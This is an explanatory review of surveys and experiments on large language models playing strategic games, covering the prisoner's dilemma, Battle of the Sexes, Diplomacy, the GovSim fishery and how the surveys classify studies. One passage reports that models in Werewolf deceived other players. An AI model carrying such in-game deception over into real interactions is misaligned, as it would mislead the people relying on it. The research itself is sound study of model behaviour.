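# Surveys of large language models as strategic actors, and what they cover

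## Games, payoffs and how a language model is made to play

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write text in reply to what it is given. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. They also run agents, which are programs that buy, book, write software or negotiate on somebody's behalf. An agent soon has to deal with other parties that have their own aims, and how well it does then depends on their choices as well as its own. Since 2023, researchers have put language models in such situations in several hundred studies, mostly using games and negotiations, and about a dozen surveys have tried to organize the results. Both the studies and the surveys take most of their vocabulary from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others choose.

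### The parts of a game

Here, a game has players, and each player has a set of strategies, which are plans for what to do in every situation that can come up. When all players move once and at the same time, a strategy is a choice of action or a lottery over actions. Each combination of strategies gives each player a payoff, a number representing how much that player likes the result. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds information to this list, meaning what each player knows about the game and about the other players.

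The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, a prosecutor questions two arrested partners separately and offers each a deal. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both confess. The game began as an experiment in early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had colleagues play it a hundred times in a row (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997). Studies of language models usually keep the game's structure but leave out the story about prisoners. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) used the payoffs below, where the first number in each cell goes to Ann and the second to Ben.

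| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting earns her more points either way, and the same is true for Ben because he has the same payoffs. If each player tries only to maximize their own points, both therefore defect and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

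Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In symbols, with u₁ and u₂ for the two players' payoffs, the pair (a, b) is an equilibrium if u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(a′, b) for every alternative a′ and u₂(a, b) ≥ u₂(a, b′) for every alternative b′. An equilibrium doesn't have to be good for any player. In this game, at 3, 3, either player can get 5 by defecting. At 0, 5 or 5, 0, the player with 0 can get 1 by defecting. At 1, 1, a player who switches alone drops to 0, so only mutual defection is an equilibrium.

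The exact numbers matter less than their order. Any game of this shape is a prisoner's dilemma if the temptation to defect (5) exceeds the reward for cooperating together (3), which exceeds the punishment for defecting together (1), which exceeds the payoff of the lone cooperator (0). For repeated play, some theorists also require the reward to be at least the average of the highest and lowest payoffs, here 2.5, because otherwise the players could earn more by taking turns exploiting each other.

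The prisoner's dilemma is not a zero-sum game. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss, so the two payoffs add up to the same total in every cell. (The total may be a constant other than zero, which makes no strategic difference.) Here the totals are 6, 5, 5 and 2, and when the players move from 3, 3 to 1, 1, both lose two points.

### Zero-sum, common-interest and general-sum

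Matching pennies is zero-sum. Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin, and Ann wins if the sides match.

| | Ben: heads | Ben: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Ann: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Whichever cell they land in, somebody wishes they had switched, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal chances.

In a common-interest game, all players rank the outcomes the same way. Say Ann and Ben have lost each other at a station with two exits.

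| | Ben: north exit | Ben: south exit |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: north exit** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: south exit** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

They have nothing to quarrel about, though they can still miss each other.

The Battle of the Sexes lies between these two. Ann prefers football and Ben prefers ballet, but neither gets anything out of going alone. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) singles out this game and the prisoner's dilemma for close study.

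| | Ben: football | Ben: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: football** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: ballet** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The players' combined payoffs in the four outcomes are 3, 0, 0 and 3, so the game is not zero-sum. It is not common-interest either, because the players disagree about which outcome is best. Spending either evening together is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each player picks their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet only four times in nine and average 2/3 of a point each, less than either would get by always giving way to the other. If they took turns over many evenings, each would average 1.5 points.

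Games like this one are usually called "general-sum", but the term has two senses. In the strict sense it covers every game, because the payoffs may or may not add up to a constant. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses this sense when it describes the general-sum framework as placing no limits on what agents want. Shortly afterwards it refers to "mixed-motive (general sum) games", as though the two terms meant the same. The literature mostly uses "general-sum" in this narrower sense, for games that are neither zero-sum nor common-interest.

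Games in this middle ground are called "mixed-motive" because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that there are 144 different two-player, two-action games if one records only how each player ranks the four outcomes, and that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. With a third player, pure conflict almost disappears, because two of the three can usually gain by siding against the other.

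A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by defecting but all lose if all defect. Du and colleagues explain the difference with a football team. Paying each player a bonus per goal makes the game mixed-motive, since a striker may now shoot when a pass would serve the team better. It becomes a social dilemma if the opposing manager offers a much larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal. Battle of the Sexes is mixed-motive but not a social dilemma, because Ann's best choice depends on Ben's. If he is going to the ballet, she should go too. Their difficulty is settling on one of two acceptable evenings, so a model that resists every temptation to defect could still play the game very badly.

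A game's label is worth checking against its payoffs. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) introduces rock-paper-scissors as a zero-sum game. The ordinary version is zero-sum, but the paper's version, taken from an experiment with people, is formally general-sum because it pays 3 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Random play is still an equilibrium and earns each player an average of 2/3 of a point per round, but two players who took turns winning would average 1 point each.

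### Repetition and information

A one-shot game is played once. In a repeated game, the same players meet several times and can respond to each other's earlier moves. How they play depends heavily on whether they know which round is the last. If they do, both defect in that round because neither can be punished later. Since cooperating in the round before can't change that outcome, both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. It requires a known last round, so it doesn't apply when the end is uncertain.

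The prompt that Tirapongprasert and colleagues wrote gives a 70% chance that the game continues after each round. Imagine an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and defects for ever after, a strategy known as grim trigger. A player who always cooperates earns 3 a round over an expected 3.33 rounds, or 10 points. One who defects from the beginning earns 5 once and then 1 a round, about 7.3 in all. Cooperation wins, and with these payoffs it goes on winning as long as the chance of another round stays above one half. (The games in fact always ran for thirty rounds. With a true 70% chance, about three games in 100,000 would last that long, and the prompt does give the round number.)

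Games also differ in what the players know. Information is complete when every player knows all the available strategies and payoffs, and incomplete when a player knows something that another doesn't, as when a seller cannot tell how much a buyer would pay. Some authors use "incomplete" more loosely. Tirapongprasert and colleagues apply it to their games although the prompt includes every payoff, because the model is not told which fixed rule its opponent follows.

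### From payoff table to prompt

A language model takes in and produces text, so an experimenter has to describe the game in words and convert the model's replies into moves. Akata and colleagues set out a loop for doing this, which Affonso (2026) later adopted for 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*.

The experimenter's program writes the payoff table as sentences, such as "If both cooperate, you get 3 and the opponent gets 3." It then adds the history of play and a request for a move. Tirapongprasert and colleagues prompt the model to think step by step about what the opponent is likely to do, and to finish with a line that begins "FINAL ACTION" and names one of the two options. The program reads the model's move from that line, looks up the points for the two players' moves, and adds the round to the history. It then sends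 the whole prompt again, with the updated history, for the next round. The model does not change between rounds, and its only record of earlier rounds is the history in the prompt, which covers the last ten rounds in the study by Tirapongprasert and colleagues and all of them in Affonso's.

The opponent can be a person, a different model (cross-play), a copy of the same model (self-play) or a simple fixed rule. A common rule is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move.

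Choices at each step in the loop can affect the result. The words "cooperate" and "defect" suggest which option is right, and a model's training data probably includes a good deal about the prisoner's dilemma. Akata and colleagues therefore called the options F and J, while Affonso drew the letters at random and shuffled their order. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) instead used a prompt that names the game. Its pilot study compared several wordings, because the instructions heavily influence how the model plays, and kept the one with the most consistent results. Parsing also matters. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, asked for a single letter and repeated the question until they got one, discarding every other answer.

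A model may also misread the game, which is easy to check by asking it questions during play. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) asked models what the lowest payoff in a round was, what player A did in round 5 and how many points B had. The three models tested, all long superseded, mostly scored between 80% and 100%, but Llama 2 did much worse on totals until the prompt included the running score.

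In game theory, a payoff measures what a player wants. Experimenters pay human subjects so that the points matter to them. A language model gets a number and, usually, an instruction to collect as many points as it can. If it cooperates in the final round, when the other player can no longer retaliate, it may have reasoned badly or given weight to something besides points. Affonso saw this behaviour in several of Anthropic's Claude models and acknowledges that the experiment's design cannot show which explanation is right.

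### Three purposes

Researchers run these experiments for different reasons, and the same move can count as a success for one purpose and a failure for another.

Some researchers want to test ability, so they need a standard of good play, such as an equilibrium, a best response or a win rate. Wang and colleagues had models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programmed opponents whose patterns an attentive player can exploit. The strongest models won more often than people had against the same opponents.

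Other researchers want models to stand in for human subjects, who are slow to recruit and have to be paid. They judge a model by how closely its behaviour matches people's, including their mistakes. Gao and Raffo compared five small open models with people who had cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. One model, Qwen, cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Gao and Raffo concluded that such models are not yet reliable substitutes. Larger models come closer by some measures. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT passed a behavioural Turing test, which checks whether a model's choices could pass for a person's, in every game. Yet in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can refuse it and leave both with nothing, GPT accepted as little as $1 in all 100 simulations, less than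 people typically insist on.

The remaining purpose is to predict how deployed agents will behave when they buy, sell or negotiate for someone. Bare payoff tables support this purpose least of the three. Behavior in the game has to carry over to the job. Affonso's 25 models cooperated at rates from 1.5% to 71.5%, so the choice of model may matter. But he tested the most advanced models only once in each condition, and he did not vary the story around the payoffs at scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that such studies have typically given a script to a plain model, without the tools or added reasoning components that agents have.

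### Kinds of review

Reviews of such experiments also differ in what they can establish. In a narrative survey, the authors choose the studies they consider important and arrange them as they see fit, so it is useful for learning a field but unreliable for counting anything in it. In a systematic review, the reviewers fix and report their question, search terms and rules for including studies, so that someone else could repeat the search and get much the same list. A meta-analysis combines the numbers from comparable studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Affonso's human benchmark, cooperation of about 37% in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, comes from a meta-analysis. A review's title doesn't reliably show which kind it is. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025) calls itself a "systematic survey" and Hao and colleagues call theirs a "systematic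 review", but in computer science "systematic" often means little more than well organised, so a reader has to check for the search terms and inclusion rules.

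## The surveys: what each counts as strategic and how it sorts the studies

Four surveys deal mainly with language models as players, each with a different aim. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *LLM as a Mastermind*, ask what strategic reasoning is and how to improve it in language models. Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios*, treat games as a test of social intelligence, meaning the ability to understand a social situation, work out what others intend and believe, and behave suitably. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* covers how the two fields influence each other. Hao and colleagues want one theory for all systems in which several language models interact.

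The first of these surveys came out in April 2024 and the last in January 2026. Feng and colleagues' survey came out in December 2024 and appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* first came out in February 2025, and its conference version from that August keeps the same three-part plan and much the same assessment of models as players.

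### What gets in

Zhang and colleagues give the most careful definition. They define strategic reasoning as the ability to anticipate and influence others' actions in a competitive or cooperative setting. It has four features: the reasoner pursues a goal, several agents affect one another, each agent must predict the others' actions from limited information, and each must adapt as the others act and the situation changes. Solving a maths problem has only the first feature because it involves no other agents.

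An appendix states this formally. Player i picks the strategy sᵢ that maximizes E[uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)], where uᵢ is that player's payoff, s₋ᵢ is everyone else's strategies, and the expectation E depends on what player i believes about them. The formula covers anticipation directly. It also covers influence, because a strategy is a plan for the whole game and the others' later moves can depend on what player i did earlier. Payoffs must stay within fixed limits but can have any sum, so the definition includes zero-sum, common-interest and mixed-motive games.

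Zhang and colleagues leave out Generative Agents, a well-known 2023 simulation by Park and colleagues of 25 characters living in a small town, because the characters do no obvious strategic reasoning. They also leave out teamwork in which nobody has to adjust to a teammate. But their list of studies doesn't strictly follow these rules. It includes a test of whether ChatGPT could predict share prices, where no other agent responds to the model, and BigToM and OpenToM, in which a model answers questions about what the characters in a story believe.

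Hao and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that any interaction among agents can be written as a game, so any system of several language models belongs in their survey. This criterion includes Park's 25 characters and MetaGPT, which divides a software project among agents playing a project manager, an architect and a developer. It also includes Chain-of-Agents, in which worker agents read successive parts of a long text and a manager combines what they found.

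If every agent in such a system has the same payoff, the agents' interests don't conflict, even though the system can be written as a game. They only have to divide up work and pass on information. That can be hard, but how they do it is poor evidence of how an agent behaves when it could gain by cheating.

Feng and colleagues restrict themselves to agents with preferences, beliefs and reasoning in "game-theoretic scenarios", a phrase they explain mostly by example. One example is the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other takes whatever the first leaves. The second player has no decision to make, so the first has nothing to predict, and every dollar given away is a dollar lost. Strictly, this is a test of generosity, and it fails Zhang and colleagues' requirement that the agents affect one another. (Their own list nevertheless includes studies that use it.)

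*Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* has three parts, and in much of the work it covers, the model isn't a player. One part, like the other surveys, covers games as tests of models. Another covers game theory as a tool for understanding and training models. For example, researchers have used the Shapley value to measure how much each word of a prompt contributes to the answer. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's earnings that gives each member the average of what they add over every order in which the team could have assembled. The third part covers economic models of a society with language models in it. In some of these, the language model competes with human writers. In others, companies compete over the language model, as when advertisers bid to influence the next word it produces.

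It is not always obvious whether the language models in a study count as players. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* puts the advertising auction in a 2024 study by Duetting and colleagues among games that are about language models but don't include them as players, but Hao and colleagues describe the models in that study as the bidders.

A newer survey, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers only the training strand. It reviews ways of bringing a model's behaviour into line with what people want, mainly through further training after the model has learned to write. The players are usually competing versions of a model. If people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no single score can reproduce those preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. Several methods therefore set two versions of a model against each other,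 training each to produce the answer that people prefer. In the basic form of this game, the equilibrium version wins at least half its comparisons against any alternative.

The two versions' chances of winning add up to 1, so the basic game in this literature is effectively zero-sum. Motives become mixed when the people who give feedback disagree. Cai and colleagues describe work on groups who might misreport their preferences to steer the final model in their favor. The survey sorts the field by three difficulties: people want different things, aims at different levels can conflict (a user's wishes and the law, for instance), and values change over time. None of this work shows how well a finished model plays games.

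Some broader surveys also touch on the subject. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives strategic behaviour one chapter in a general account of agents. A 2023 survey by Chen Gao and colleagues covers simulations populated by language models, and Zhang and colleagues count it among earlier reviews that mention some aspects of strategic reasoning but do not focus on it. Hu and colleagues' 2024 survey of game-playing agents is closer to the subject, and sorts the work by the parts of an agent and by the genre of game. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* describes Hu's survey as covering the skills such an agent needs, including perception, memory, role-playing and reasoning. Hu's categories suit someone building an agent, but they do not show whether the players' interests conflict.

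### Settings, talk and the elements of a game

Zhang and colleagues sort the studies by setting. Their diagram has 61 entries: 16 under societal simulation, 9 under economic simulation, 11 under game theory and 25 under gaming, which covers board, card, video and conversation games. One benchmark, MAgIC, appears twice. The "game theory" heading fits poorly with the other three, because game theory is a way of analysing situations and would apply to most of the entries under them. In practice, Zhang and colleagues use the heading for payoff tables and repeated games.

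Sorting by setting also separates studies that belong together. Fu and colleagues (2023) and Xia and colleagues (2024) both had models haggle over a price as buyer and seller, but the diagram puts the first study under society, as negotiation, and the second under the economy, as business. A reader who wants to know how models bargain has to look in both places.

Feng and colleagues first sort games by how much the players communicate. In choice-focusing games, they communicate little or not at all. This group includes the classic payoff-table games, poker, auctions, chess and the video game StarCraft II. Talk is central to communication-focusing games, which include negotiation, Diplomacy and hidden-role games such as Werewolf, where players try to work out who is secretly on the other side.

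The division suits language models, which produce both talk and moves as text. But it doesn't group games by their payoffs. Poker, which is zero-sum, and the prisoner's dilemma, which isn't, fall on the same side. The ultimatum game falls on both sides, even though the offer and the refusal work the same way in each. Feng and colleagues list it among the classic games and again among negotiations, as part of a platform called NegotiationArena.

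They also divide the agent into preferences (what it wants), beliefs (what it takes to be true about the world and the other players) and reasoning (how it gets from these to a move), and they collect a separate set of questions for each. Researchers studying preferences have asked what a model favours by default and whether it can act out a preference assigned in the prompt. Those studying beliefs have asked whether models have any, how to improve them and whether models revise them on new evidence. The work on reasoning is mostly about predicting other players and searching through possible futures.

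Separating preferences, beliefs and reasoning is the most useful idea in the four taxonomies, because one move can have several explanations. A model that cooperates in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, for example, may care about the other player's points (a preference), expect another round (a belief), or have reasoned badly. Telling these apart takes further tests, such as changing the payoffs or asking the model which round it is.

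Feng and colleagues don't always keep the three separate. They describe how each can change the others, and their example of beliefs changing preferences is a study in which GPT-4 at first favoured fairness but turned to retaliation after a betrayal. A change in preferences would explain this, but so would a change in beliefs alone, since a player whose preferences haven't changed also stops cooperating once it expects to be cheated.

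*Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* contrasts two groups of studies of models as players. It finds that models struggle with payoff tables but show human-like strategies in richer settings such as Werewolf, auctions and bargaining. It suggests that in the richer settings a player can sometimes infer from the text what would otherwise take calculation. This is plausible, but the two groups of studies also use different standards. A payoff table often has a best move that a model can miss, whereas the evidence from Werewolf is that models deceived, built trust and led others, which they could do without playing well.

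Hao and colleagues sort studies by the elements of a game: players, strategies, payoffs and information. Every game has all four, so they don't separate one kind of game from another. For example, COPPER, a method for making cooperating agents reflect on their contributions, appears under players, payoffs and information. The scheme works well as a checklist for describing a single study, but not for counting how many studies there are of each kind.

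| Survey | Date | Scope | How it selects papers | How it sorts them | General-sum games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | April 2024 | Strategic reasoning by language models among other agents | No search procedure reported | Society, economy, game theory, gaming | No category; a mention of mixed-motive situations under game theory |
| Feng and colleagues | December 2024, journal version 2025 | Social agents in game-theoretic scenarios | No search procedure reported | Choice or communication; preference, belief, reasoning; ways of evaluating | No main category; a guide to choosing tests groups social dilemmas and coordination games |
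| *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* | February 2025, conference version August 2025 | Influence between game theory and language models, both ways | No search procedure reported | Games as tests, game theory in training, models of society | No category |
| Hao and colleagues | January 2026 | All systems of several language models | No search procedure reported | Players, strategies, payoffs, information | "Mixed-motive" is one of three kinds of system under players |

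### How the surveys choose and read studies

All four surveys describe themselves as "systematic", but they are narrative surveys, because none lists the databases searched, the search terms, a cut-off date or the rules for rejecting a paper. Feng and colleagues mention a comprehensive search for experimental results but do not give enough detail for anyone to repeat it.

The 25 entries under gaming and 11 under game theory don't establish that researchers studied gaming twice as much. A topic may be missing from a survey because it is rare or because its compilers didn't come across it. Agreement among the surveys is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on many of the same studies. For instance, all four cite GTBench, a set of ten games for testing models against each other.

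Even when the surveys cite the same study, they can give opposite impressions of it. In 2023 Jiangjie Chen and colleagues put models into a simulated auction house called AucArena, where they had to manage budgets over a series of lots. Zhang and colleagues cite the study as showing that models can take part in auctions effectively, and *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* says the models managed their budgets well. According to Feng and colleagues, the experiments showed that even GPT-4 struggles with long-term planning over many rounds. Both accounts can be right, since an agent may bid competently but plan badly.

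Feng and colleagues go furthest in trying to sum up performance. They collect scores from 17 games, divide each by the highest possible score and set a pass mark of 60%, for which they cite a paper on ChatGPT and the American medical licensing exam. The results are peculiar. In Werewolf, the agent failed even though it won 52% of its games, as often as the human players did. In the prisoner's dilemma, the score is how often the model defected, which is its dominant strategy. GPT-3.5 defected 34.6% of the time and also failed. Two models with perfect scores would defect against each other and, with the payoffs used earlier, get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

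They also conclude that agents do better in communication-focusing games than in choice-focusing ones. This may be true, but we can't tell from their numbers, because the bargaining scores measure how efficient or fair the agreements were, the poker score measures correct decisions, and the models differ from row to row.

### Where do Diplomacy and a shared fishery go?

Diplomacy is one example of what the categories leave out. In this board game, seven players each run a European power. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. An attack usually needs another player's support, but players are free to break their promises. If the points for a win or a shared draw always add up to the same total, the game is constant-sum. Yet any two neighbours can gain together at the expense of a third, so for most of the game a player has partners as well as rivals.

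The other example is a lake that several boats fish. Suppose the lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish and starts full, and the fish left at the end of each year double by the next, up to that limit. If five boats take 10 tonnes each, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so the boats can keep fishing at that rate indefinitely. If each takes 20, they catch twice as much this year but leave no fish for later years. A single boat always gets more this year by taking more, and it bears only part of the later loss. This is a social dilemma played over many rounds. The best-known version for language models is GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which the agents can also discuss what to do.

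Zhang and colleagues group Diplomacy with Werewolf and Avalon as conversation games, under gaming. All three depend on talk and deceit, but Werewolf has two fixed teams, whereas alliances in Diplomacy form and break as the players' interests change. The same heading includes Welfare Diplomacy, a variant in which players also score points by keeping smaller armies than they could support. This makes the game general-sum, because everyone can do well by staying at peace, but the taxonomy has no way to record that difference. The survey doesn't include a shared fishery. One could go under economic simulation, which includes resource allocation, under repeated games, or under societal simulation, where norms shape what agents do.

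Feng and colleagues class both Diplomacy and GovSim as communication-focusing. Diplomacy has its own heading, and GovSim comes under negotiation, shortly after a simulation of restaurants competing for customers. They stress talk because successful communication proved critical to cooperation in GovSim, where negotiation made up 62% of the dialogue. But the incentive to overfish would exist even if nobody spoke. The survey puts the public goods game on the other side of its main division, although that game poses much the same problem, since each player is tempted to let the others pay for something that benefits everyone. An experiment that ran the same fishery with and without talk would show how much talking helps, but half of it would belong on each side of the division.

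*Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* doesn't discuss Diplomacy or the fishery. Diplomacy would fit easily among its communication games, but the fishery would fit less well because it is too long and open-ended for a payoff table and doesn't need communication.

Hao and colleagues come closest to having a place for both. They put a study of Diplomacy variants under mixed-motive systems, and Cicero, the Meta program that first reached human level at Diplomacy, under strategies. They leave out GovSim, but its fishery would fit under mixed-motive systems, where they discuss a public goods game, or equally well under payoffs, which covers penalties for misusing resources. Only their taxonomy, of the four, has a heading for how the players' interests relate, so their definition of that heading matters.

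### A formula that lets every game in

Hao and colleagues describe mixed-motive games with a formula. Write sᵢ for player i's private payoff and c for a payoff that the whole team shares. Then the payoff that player i acts on, when the players' choices are a, is

uᵢ(a) = αᵢ sᵢ(a) + (1 − αᵢ) c(a), with αᵢ between 0 and 1 inclusive.

The weight αᵢ measures self-interest, so a player with a weight in the middle cares partly about itself and partly about the group. The idea is appealing, but the definition excludes no games. If every weight is 1, the second term disappears and uᵢ = sᵢ. The formula places no conditions on sᵢ, so the payoffs can be anything, including those of matching pennies, which is pure conflict. If every weight is 0, all players have the same payoff c, so the definition also covers the two people looking for each other at the station.

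Ruling out weights of 0 and 1 would not fix the problem. For any payoffs uᵢ, any shared payoff c and any weight αᵢ above 0, setting sᵢ = (uᵢ − (1 − αᵢ)c)/αᵢ makes the formula return uᵢ. In matching pennies with a weight of one half, for example, c can be 0 everywhere and the private payoffs can be doubled to 2 and −2. The formula then returns the original payoffs of 1 and −1, so the game is as competitive as before.

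The formula is informative only if someone fixes the private and shared payoffs in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, let the private payoff be a player's own points and the shared payoff be the average of the two players' points. Both players have the same weight, so their payoffs are as follows.

| Weight on own points | Both cooperate | Cooperating alone | Defecting alone | Both defect |
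|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 1 |

A weight of 1 gives the original game, and defecting is always better at any weight above 0.6. Between 0.2 and 0.6, a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector, so the game is what game theorists call Chicken. Below 0.2, cooperating is always better. The weight is a good way to describe how much an agent cares about the group, and an experimenter could vary it through the prompt, but the kind of game still depends on the resulting payoffs.

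The definitions of the other two kinds of system have similar problems. Hao and colleagues define competitive systems as games with conflicting objectives that are "possibly zero-sum", and then give the condition for a Nash equilibrium, which applies to every game. They classify GTBench as competitive, although they describe it as including negotiation, where both sides can usually gain from a deal. It is safer to check a game's payoffs against the definitions of zero-sum and common-interest games, and to call the game mixed-motive only if it meets neither.

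### The gaps the surveys name

The surveys repeatedly complain that the field lacks a common test. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers kept building new scenarios instead of exploring established ones in depth, so nobody could compare their methods. Feng and colleagues agree, but warn that the classic games are probably in the models' training data already and that a standard set of games would eventually end up there too. They therefore suggest generating new games, either by changing the payoffs while keeping the basic mechanics or by retelling a known game as a different story. They also concede that most of the studies they cite used models from OpenAI's GPT series, which makes it risky to generalize to other models.

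Zhang and colleagues also noted that nobody had systematically worked out how large or capable a model must be to simulate strategic tasks of a given difficulty. They speculated that making general-purpose models bigger would not be enough for them to master strategic reasoning, because it depends on understanding intentions and adjusting to them. They wrote this months before the first reasoning models came out, and the leading developers have since gone well beyond the kind of training they were discussing.

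The first version of *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* lists six directions for research. Three concern models as players. One is to build agents that can carry their skill from one game to another, since researchers have mostly validated their methods in particular scenarios. Another is to design measures of reasoning for language models instead of borrowing them from experiments on people. The third is to develop a theory of why models play as they do. A further direction is to use models as components in theoretical work, for example in place of an idealized source of information that a theorem assumes.

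The remaining two surveys use "cooperative" in different senses. One calls for training to make more use of cooperative game theory, which studies how groups form and divide what they earn. The other is about cooperation in the everyday sense, between people and several language models at once. Earlier economic models mostly treated people and language models as competitors, and the survey calls for rules that would give language models reason to work together on tasks people set them.

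Hao and colleagues want agents that can organize other agents, strategies that keep improving through play, and more rigorous mathematics for games in which players have private information. The mathematics would include rules under which an agent does best by telling the truth. Their examples of current practice mostly involve teamwork. Their survey's table of 15 representative benchmarks mostly covers software, data science, finance and planning. It omits GTBench and GameBench (a set of nine games), although they discuss both elsewhere.

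None of the four surveys lists general-sum games by name as a gap. Feng and colleagues come close when they ask for "pluralistic" scenarios, in which agents from different cultures pursue partly conflicting goals. Hao and colleagues come closer, writing that most realistic settings mix cooperation with competition and that research on language models in such settings has only recently begun.

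## Social dilemmas, coordination and guessing games

The surveys base their account of how language models handle social dilemmas on experiments from 2023 and 2024. Developers have since replaced the tested models several times, so the results describe past models. Some of the results reflect the researchers' choice of opponents as much as the models.

### The early results

Akata and colleagues began with three GPT models and 1,224 games of ten rounds each, and later added Claude 2 and Llama 2. They scored each player by dividing its points by the most it could have earned if both players had tried to maximize that player's points. GPT-4 did best overall, scoring 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma family and 0.80 in the family that includes Battle of the Sexes.

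This scoring rewards exploitation. In the main prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. Two players who always cooperate score 0.8 each, but to score 1, a player must defect while the other cooperates in every round.

Their best-known finding is that GPT-4 was unforgiving. When a scripted opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in all the rest. That earned it 90 points, whereas cooperating throughout would have earned 72, because the opponent never retaliated. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what the opponent would do, it defected in all ten rounds. It started cooperating again in round 3 when they told it instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

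Akata and colleagues also call GPT-4 selfish, but that label fits its play less well. It cooperated with a copy of itself in every round, including the last, where defecting would have gained it 2 points at no risk. Its strategy was close to grim trigger, which never defects first.

Fontana and colleagues tested weaker models and found more cooperation. They ran each 100-round game 100 times against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do, and were especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. But a random opponent doesn't respond to the model's moves, so cooperating can't win its cooperation later, and defecting earns more in every round. The models were prompted to earn as many points as possible in the long run.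 By that standard, the two "nicer" models played worse than Llama 3, although they weren't told that the opponent was random.

Results from GovSim, the simulated fishery from the previous section, were less encouraging. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes them as societies of agents overusing a common resource. Overfishing is harder to interpret than a single defection, because an agent that takes too much may be greedy or may have failed to work out next year's stock.

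### What later models do when they meet the same player again

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tried to identify each model's underlying strategy, rather than just record its moves against one opponent. They asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, repeating each question 50 times. They used the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, labelled the options L and R, and described the game's length only as "several rounds".

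Four of the five models always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times in 50. All five cooperated after mutual cooperation. After the other player had exploited them, four always defected, while Llama 3.3 cooperated 13 times in 50. The models differed most after they had defected and the other player had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4 went back to cooperating, GPT-4o kept defecting, and GPT-5 cooperated 27 times in 50.

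Claude's strategy, called Forgiver, cooperates unless it was the only one to cooperate in the previous round. An opponent that always defects gets 5, then 1 while Forgiver retaliates, then 5 again when Forgiver resumes cooperating, and so on. That averages 3, the same as cooperating. If the game never ends, the opponent gains nothing by defecting, so Forgiver is an equilibrium strategy. But if there is any chance that the game stops after each round, the opponent does slightly better by defecting, because each 5 comes before the 1. With a 1% chance of stopping, only the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama were still equilibria.

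The models also differed in how they adapted to a change in the game. Pal and colleagues raised the chance of the game stopping, in steps, from 1% to 50%, which should make players less tolerant because they have less to lose in future rounds. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative, but Claude and Llama played as before. In games that all players knew would last ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last round. Full backward induction would require defecting earlier too, but no model did.

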